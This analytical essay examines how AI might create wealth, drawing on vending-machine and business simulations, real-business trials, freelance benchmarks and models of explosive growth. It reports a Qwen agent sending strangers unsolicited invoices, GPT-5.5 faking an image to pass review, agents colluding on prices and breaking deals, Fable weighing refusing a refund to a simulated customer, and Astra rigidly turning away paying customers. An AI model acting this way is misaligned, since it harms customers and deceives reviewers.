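| The whole economy grows much faster | Yearly output, adjusted for inflation | Work that AI can't yet do |

Making the economy richer is a different goal from making one business richer, as an invented example shows. Five shops each sell 1,000 lamps a month for $10, and each lamp costs them $9. One shop gets an AI that cuts its cost to $6, so its monthly profit rises from $1,000 to $4,000. If the other four get the same AI, competition may push the price down to $7. The economy is then richer because each shop's customers save $3,000 a month, but each shop's profit is back to $1,000.

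### Simulated businesses

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and deliveries can arrive late. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200.

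Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model makes about a quarter of that. The top score has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach the human figure. It could easily take less, since Astra's lead over Opus 5 alone equals more than five months of growth at that rate.

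Newer models have not always done better. Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, reports in his talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable scored below the older Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8, he points to Anthropic's statement that Anthropic had dropped a part of training meant to teach business skills. If that is the reason, general progress did not make up for the lost practice, as Reed would expect. But Petersson's explanation is a guess until somebody trains the same model with and without that part.

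*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a harder problem. Its agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. They can't see how satisfied customers are and must infer it from cancellations and complaints. Competitors also keep raising what customers expect. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with more than $1 million. None of the models beat a simple program that follows fixed rules, though the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers presumably wrote those rules knowing how the simulation worked.

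Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 at running the software company but worse at running the vending machine. Business skill may therefore be several skills that improve separately, like skill at AI research.

Another weakness of simulations is that an agent may treat customers differently when it suspects they aren't real. Petersson describes a run in which Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be harmed.

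### Real customers

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three of the newest models each start five real businesses, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the totals.

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales from all five businesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
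| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

Astra came first by doing very little, which this score rewards over three days. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned paying customers away.

Fable spent about $1,710 and took in $698, or 41 cents for each dollar spent. Its best sellers were energy reports that builders need for permits and funeral programmes printed the same day. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and Fable would have nearly broken even if the extra orders cost little to fill. But the losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

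Andon Labs had banned unsolicited sales messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer rules, in which seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers and used about $2,800 worth of computing. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's code. When email providers limited its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. The researchers stopped it and cancelled the invoices. If a few strangers had paid, the agent's score would have gone up, and training on that score would have taught it to do it again.

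Longer trials have gone badly too. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs gave a Claude agent to run, with $100,000 and two human employees. Five months after opening, $60,000 remained, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk said it was almost as though he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist.

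At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs also runs, Petersson's team asked the AI manager to justify the opening hours. It looked at past sales, found none outside those hours, and concluded that the hours were right. But the café had never been open at any other time, so no amount of thinking about the existing records could show how many people would come at 9 p.m. To find out, the manager would have to keep the café open late for a few weeks and pay the staff to work.

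### Why money is a poor training signal

A bank balance is as clear a score as a program's running time, but it is much less useful for working out which of an agent's changes helped.

Suppose Fable wants to know whether a new web page raises the share of visitors who buy from 1.7% to 2%. The standard formula for sizing a clinical trial gives about 32,000 clicks for each version of the page. Fable's five businesses got about 650 clicks in 77 hours, so at that rate the comparison would take more than ten months. A jump to 4% could be detected in about eight days, but most improvements are smaller. By contrast, an agent that speeds up a training program can usually tell within a few runs whether a change worked.

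The noise shrinks as a business grows. A website with a million visits a day could run the same comparison in about an hour and a half. AI may therefore learn to improve large online companies long before it learns to start small ones. Even a large company, though, has to wait years to find out whether a new factory was a good idea.

Rivals react to whatever works, and having more customers doesn't solve that problem. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes three agents with competing machines on one street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, tried to become a wholesaler and used discounts to pressure the others. Unlike a theorem, which stays proved when other mathematicians improve, a pricing strategy that made money last month may lose money this month because a competitor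 copied it. Agents could probably get better at bargaining by practising against one another, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, but they would still need real customers to learn what people want to buy.

### Freelance work

Freelancers find out whether their work succeeded sooner than shopkeepers do, because the client can judge the finished job. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, such as floor plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

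The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Part of the gain came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticises the work until it finds the work acceptable or the budget runs out. Unlike in coding, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

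A success rate of 15.8% does not yet mean much profit. The researchers allowed Fable up to $150 of computing per project. If it used the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average project price of $633. The actual computing cost is lower because many projects stayed under the limit, but somebody also has to pick out the good results.

That last job is hard to automate. The researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' work. But it then accepted two to three times as much of two newer models' work as people did. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which could be caught only by opening the 3D model. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it might still be useful for training. However, a model could learn to fool it, just as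 it could learn to fool AI reviewers of proofs.

The test's projects also leave out much of what freelancers do, including physical work, dealing directly with clients, and anything whose value takes a long time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise with AI's real usefulness, but say that even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job, because somebody has already defined each task and collected the files.

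### How AI companies grow

An AI company can grow rich by selling models that help other people with their work, even if it has no agent that runs a business well.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. By that measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Comparing companies' revenue requires care because they can count sales through partners differently. Axios reported that an earlier figure for OpenAI had been $20 billion higher because it counted those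 sales in full, as Anthropic does.

Revenue is evidence of an AI product's value that no benchmark can provide, because customers are spending their own money. It is weaker evidence when the seller makes a loss. If serving customers costs more than they pay, growth increases the loss. But if the company profits from each customer and makes a loss because it is training its next model, the loss is an investment that may pay off.

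Much of the money buys computing power. The chipmaker Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, roughly twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same amount of money.

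Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing, which helps to make better models. Revenue currently covers only part of the bill, and investors pay the rest because they expect the growth to continue. Two months of flat revenue therefore matter more to a company that has to persuade investors to cover half its costs than to a self-funded one, which would hardly be affected.

### A whole economy that speeds up

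Economists have long known that economies grow partly through a loop in which output pays for machines and the machines produce more output. The loop weakens because a factory with twice as many machines and the same number of workers does not make twice as much. If AI can do some of the work, investment can add labor as well as machines, and the loop weakens less.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of the economy around this idea and adds research sectors, which speed each other up through two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one sector helps the others. Better software, for example, speeds up chip design, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough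 to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In effect, the condition is that a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Suppose each dollar returns 50 cents, and people spend that on AI too, which returns 25 cents, and so on. The original dollar leads to $2 of spending in all. If each dollar returns 80 cents, the total is $5, and at 95 cents it is $20. At a dollar or more, the total has no limit.

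The example shows why a little more automation can have a large effect near the threshold. In the model, automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the economy's steady growth rate, and automating 13% makes growth explosive. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in making ordinary goods. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output in the equations becomes infinite (a "singularity") within six years.

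AI can do 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but this doesn't show that it has crossed the 13% threshold. The threshold refers to tasks in every sector, while the index's projects come from a small part of the economy and exclude physical work. Success on a test also doesn't show that real firms are using AI for such work. Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year figure as a rough illustration, and output might take many decades to explode in an economy only just past the threshold.

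### Weak links

The 13% figure depends on an assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use a standard formula in which a very large amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If AI does k times as much of the tasks that account for a share s of spending, output grows by a factor of

k^s.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), think production is more like a chain, whose strength depends on its weakest links. A restaurant with unlimited menu planning and accounting can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can make. A simple version of this idea is Amdahl's law with shares of spending instead of shares of time.

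The table shows what happens under each assumption when AI takes over 13% of the economy's work and does ever more of it.

| Increase in the automated work | Output if tasks can replace one another | Output with weak links |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.35 times | 1.13 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 times | 1.15 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.0 times | 1.15 times |

With weak links, output can rise only about 15%, however many AI workers there are. If the people who used to do the automated work all moved to the remaining tasks, the limit would be about 32%. Output can keep growing only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. If people stay in their old jobs, AI must do half of all tasks for output to double, three quarters for it to double again, and seven eighths for it to double a third time.

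Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. So the two sides disagree less about today's economy than about how quickly AI will take over human tasks. The jump from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects gives some support to those who expect this to happen quickly. But the last tasks to be automated may well be ones that test leaves out, such as nursing and plumbing.

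### Broad automation or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who later helped found the training company Mechanize, argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research accounts for only a modest part of economic growth. Much of the rest, they say, comes from more capital and from spreading better ways of working. They also think research is harder to automate than people assume. An AI that could do everything a researcher does, including handling equipment and working with colleagues, could probably do most other jobs too.

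A rough calculation supports the first part of their case, at least for a while. Suppose workers' pay makes up 60% of output, and AI adds the equivalent of half as many workers again. With the same buildings and machines, output rises by about 28%. If AI instead sped up research enough to add one percentage point to annual growth, the same gain would take about 24 years. The gains from research eventually become larger because they accumulate, and this would happen much sooner if AI made research ten or twenty times as productive.

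The second part of Erdil and Barnett's case looks weaker than it did in 2025, because some research has turned out to be easier to automate than ordinary commerce. AI has probably helped to double the speed of progress at Anthropic, while the best agents still fail at five out of six freelance projects and can't run a shop. Erdil and Barnett could fairly reply that AI researchers work at computers, and that their argument still applies to biologists.

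So far neither route has had much effect on most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or jobs in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Their answers about productivity are opinions rather than measurements, and concern models much weaker than those of late 2026. Most forecasts of AI have also been too low. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption would predict that many firms use AI but few have noticed a benefit.

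### Earning before the goal is reached

Creating wealth differs from proving theorems and curing disease because partial success earns money right away. An incomplete proof doesn't establish its theorem, and a company can't sell a drug that fails its last trial. But if a new AI model does slightly more of its customers' work, its developer may have more revenue the next month, which it can spend on chips or on the data that Reed thinks AI lacks. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this loop, since money may remove bottlenecks that better algorithms can't.

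The economic loop also makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to achieve. When AI's earnings pay for computing power, that computing power becomes part of the feedback loop, so progress could keep speeding up even if the feedback from better algorithms alone were too weak. Chips would still take time to make, though, and higher demand might raise their price before supply increased.

A single agent faces a similar threshold. If it spends $100 and earns $90, a thousand copies lose a thousand times as much. If it earns $110 a month later and reinvests everything, its budget more than triples in a year. The shift from loss to growth could therefore be sudden. An agent that earns 41 cents per dollar spent, like Fable, is worth nothing as a business, but a version two or three times as good might be worth copying as many times as the available chips allow. The copies would soon compete for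 the same customers, though, since only so many people need a funeral programme on a given day. To keep growing, the agents would have to keep finding new businesses, which takes much broader skill than running the first one.

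## Rival orders of difficulty

Whether making money is harder for AI than curing a disease depends on which obstacle matters most. Kelly worries most about the time experiments take, Reed about missing data, and Teslo about cost and permission. Ranking the goals by each of these obstacles gives a different order.

### Five rankings

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei ranks tasks by how easy their results are to check. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone would judge alike and that a program can check within seconds, many at a time. The program's scores should also match the quality of the answers closely and show how much better one answer is than another. At the other extreme, anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in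 a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests, as biologists did for protein shapes with the Protein Data Bank.

The table ranks one specific version of each goal from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest) on the resources needed to check results and on four other obstacles.

| Goal | Cost of checking | Serial time | Need for new data | Need for permission | Gap between present knowledge and what is possible |
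|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a training program faster | 1: run it again | 2: each test run has to finish | 2: test runs supply it cheaply | 1: the company decides alone | 1: the chip's top speed is known |
| Prove a famous conjecture | 2: a program checks the proof, people check the statement | 1: nearly all the work is thought | 1: a proof needs none | 2: experts have to accept the formal statement | 3: some problems have no known approach |
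| Build a desktop machine that copies itself | 3: see whether the copy works | 3: many rounds, but each can be short | 5: nobody has tried most of the reactions | 3: few rules today, perhaps more if it worked | 5: even the first stages are missing |
| Cure Alzheimer's disease | 5: trials need many patients | 5: patients decline over years | 4: many records, but few follow living cells over time | 4: patients and regulators | 4: the cause is unsettled |
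| Make the world economy ten times as large | 4: statistics exist, but causes are hard to trace | 4: new factories come before the goods they make | 3: sales produce much of it every day | 5: millions of firms, customers and voters | 2: many firms don't yet use the best known methods |

The training program and the conjecture take the first two places on four of the five criteria. The order of the economy, the machine and the cure varies. Each comes last on at least one criterion, and the economy ranges from second to fifth.

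Several of these placings are debatable. Someone who trusts quantum simulations would move the self-copying machine up from fifth place for new data, because calculations from known physical laws could replace many measurements. Its last place for knowledge is easier to defend, because GiveWell points out that none of carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes, which all count as nanotechnology, allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. The economy ranks second for knowledge only because much growth comes from spreading methods that already work. It belongs lower if growing the economy tenfold requires robots that can do almost any physical job.

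Averaging the five ranks would make wealth creation slightly easier than nanotechnology, and curing disease the hardest, but an average assumes that an easy requirement makes up for a hard one. A cure still has to go through trials, even if regulators welcome it. If a goal is only as easy as its hardest requirement, all three tie. Separating them would require estimating how long each goal's hardest requirement takes, which the ranks don't show.

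### Where a science already predicts well

A wide gap between what people know and what is possible makes a goal distant, but it may also leave AI more room to outperform people. A commenter in an online discussion of nanotechnology offered the rule of thumb that the more reliable a field's predictions already are, the smaller AI's advantage is likely to be. Reliable predictions suggest that human minds, helped by computers, already suit the subject. Physics may be the most reliable science, so the commenter expected AI to have a larger advantage in fields like social science, where researchers have to untangle causes in huge data sets.

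By this rule of thumb, AI's advantage over people should be smaller in nanotechnology than in economics. Wei's law, the checking criterion, favours physics because a reliable theory gives definite answers that can be checked against a calculation or a measurement. Both could be right, since Wei's law is about how soon AI becomes good at something and the rule of thumb is about how far AI then surpasses people. Other participants objected to the rule of thumb, arguing that solving the equations of quantum mechanics depends heavily on the solver's ability, and that experiments on people would be harder to interpret for an AI too.

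The results from 2026 mostly go against the rule. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of the 50 physics calculations from Chandra and colleagues, and still answered 46 correctly when it could not search the web. The researchers doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. Other physics tests may have understated AI's ability. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that physicists rechecked 250 answers that graders had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the models. AI therefore already has a large advantage over any one physicist in breadth, speed and cost, at least for well-defined calculations.

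It is much less clear that AI has an advantage in the rest of physics. A physicist first has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues write that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, which they could not quantify, agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents focus on details that people may find dull.

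People have also chosen the problems in AI's successes. Early in 2026, OpenAI's models proposed and proved a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The physicist Andrew Strominger had picked the problem because experts had failed to solve it but it was clear enough to explain to an AI, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

Economics is a better place to look for the advantage the rule predicts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to forecast results that came out after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers. On a test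 where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors would be about 0.8 and 1.2 points.

This is a real gain in a field that predicts poorly, but Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with economists forecasting the same trials. Newer models improved little, with mean squared error on the same papers falling from 0.0233 for GPT-5.5 to 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the remaining error comes from chance in the trials, which no forecaster can remove. In physics, by contrast, the best score rose from about 60% in preliminary results in September to 98% in October, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Mistakes in the human solutions may have lowered the first figure.

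Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in tournaments for forecasting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI does well where data are plentiful but struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse. This pattern is plausible, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters.

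AI has therefore surpassed physicists at set calculations more clearly than it has surpassed the best forecasters of world events. A defender of the rule could reply that today's models owe their strengths to training on checkable tasks, and that a later AI might gain most in the messier fields. But a field's predictions may be poor because of missing measurements or chaos rather than poor reasoning. Medicine and economics have all three problems, so their poor predictions alone are weak evidence of how much AI could improve them.

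### How wording moves a goal

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Another group answered almost the same question about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. This 69-year gap is more than twice the 27 years that researchers expected the hardest of 39 individual tasks to take.

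Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and this may have made automation seem harder. The form of the question also mattered. People who gave a probability for each of several years put the 50% date for all tasks 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put it 17 years away.

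Rewording one of the four goals can also change what it requires. Curing all cancers is far harder than curing one, even if each is likely to be cured. If each of 200 cancers independently had a 99% chance of a cure by some date, the chance of curing all 200 by then would be only 13%. If each chance were 90%, it would be less than one in a billion. "All disease" covers thousands more conditions, and that goal isn't met until the hardest of them is cured.

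Deaths from a disease can also continue long after a cure is found. Doctors have had effective drugs for tuberculosis and malaria for decades, yet those two diseases and HIV/AIDS killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In a summer 2026 survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from the three diseases in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because they blamed the continuing deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems.

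A program can check the proof of a theorem, but mathematicians judge a new theory by what they can do with it over many years. Even for a single theorem, a forecast depends on how the question defines a solution. In June 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus (2024) for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part. Less than three months later, OpenAI solved one. But the Metaculus question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the question might stay open long after the proof checker Lean has verified the result.

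Turning $1,000 into a million dollars takes ten doublings, while making the world economy ten times as large takes only about 3.3. Making the million dollars is still much easier, because a small business can buy whatever it lacks and win customers from its rivals, whereas the world economy has nobody else to buy from.

The experts in the summer 2026 survey expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. At 2%, an economy takes 116 years to grow tenfold, and at 5% it still takes 47. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, which would shorten this to 24 years or less.

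### Goals that strengthen the loop

Some goals would do little for self-improvement even if AI reached them quickly, while some distant ones would help a great deal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not make chips cheaper. A robot that could wire a building might help build chip factories, and a self-copying desktop machine might eventually make the chips.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides AI development into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI invents better training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips.

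For each loop, Forethought defines *r* as the number of times output doubles when total input doubles. In its example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output becomes new input, so input grows by 1%. If 400 units then produce 40, r is 1 and growth stays at 1%. If they produce 80, r is 2 and growth rises to 2%. Human population grew faster and faster in this way for centuries. It took about 660 years to double from 400 million to 800 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

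The case for self-sustaining acceleration is weakest for software. Past research suggests an r of about 1.4 for training image-recognition models and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought cites an overall estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50%.

For chip technology, the historical figure is about 5 when researchers count every input, including equipment. Forethought lowers it to 3 because AI would supply only the thinking, then doubles it because better chips also allow more capable models. It then cuts the result to roughly 4 because further discoveries will be harder, and slightly lower still because experts think current chip designs are nearing their limits. It gives this loop about a 65% chance.

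Chip production gets about 80% because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That alone gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce materials could lower r, though people have usually found ways around shortages.

The r values add when loops run together, so two loops that each fall short at 0.6 could succeed together. Forethought gives software and chip technology together about a 75% chance of success, and all three loops about 90%. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed on its own would be higher, at 82.5% for two loops and 96.5% for three. Forethought's lower estimates fit its view that the loops could fail for the same reason, such as extra intelligence no longer helping research.

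These percentages assume that AI has already taken over all the work in the loop, so they don't measure how hard that is to achieve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to take over software first and chip production last, the reverse of the percentages' order. The delays also get longer from software to chip production. Training a new model takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

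An invented example shows how a slow loop can overtake a fast one. Suppose the software loop first doubles AI's effective computing power in three months, but each later doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The chip production loop needs two years for its first doubling, but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Software stays ahead for about nine years, until chip production overtakes it when each loop has produced between 11 and 12 doublings.

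Software may nevertheless have the most room to improve. Davidson and colleagues very roughly estimate that better software could raise effective computing power a trillionfold before reaching physical limits, compared with a millionfold for better chip technology and 100,000-fold for more chip production using only energy captured on Earth. In one of their scenarios, rapid software progress slows after about a thousandfold gain, and feedback loops in chip technology and production later restart the acceleration.

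The percentages also leave out regulation and conflict, which matter more for mines and factories than for software in a data centre. If people stopped the software loop one time in ten and the chip production loop half the time, the chances would become 45% and 40%, and the software loop would be more likely to last. Forethought's order therefore depends partly on leaving out regulation and conflict.

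### What could prove a ranking wrong

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected it to take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house, 22 before one could prove theorems that leading journals would publish, and 27 before one could solve a problem like those on the Millennium list. AI solved such a problem in three years, so the order was wrong unless a robot could already wire a house. Asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the researchers most often named computing and mathematical jobs. They may have ranked work by how hard it is for people.

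Wei's law did better on mathematics, but part of it is hard to disprove. It holds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. If AI never proves that P and NP differ, a defender can say that the problem had no solution within reach. Wei's claim that easier checking makes training easier is more testable. Forecasting world events is a partial exception, because AI reached the level of the best people even though each answer takes weeks or months to arrive. But forecasting has most of the other properties Wei lists, since its answers are objective and are already known for thousands of past questions.

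Forethought's probability estimates are harder to test, because a single success or failure can't refute a 50% estimate and no company has fully automated any of the loops yet. Once AI does nearly all the work, researchers could test the values of r by measuring whether each equal step in capability takes less time than the one before.

The best evidence on the other goals would be the order in which AI reaches them. If AI built a self-copying machine before it cured Alzheimer's, that would fit the rankings by checking, serial time and permission, and contradict those by data and present knowledge. If it made the economy ten times larger before finding the cure, that would contradict only the ranking by permission. AI has reached none of these three goals, so we can't yet tell from its record which ranking orders them correctly. Smaller results could provide evidence sooner. For example,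 if a drug for a slowly progressing disease were approved two years after its first human trial, serial time would look like a much weaker limit.
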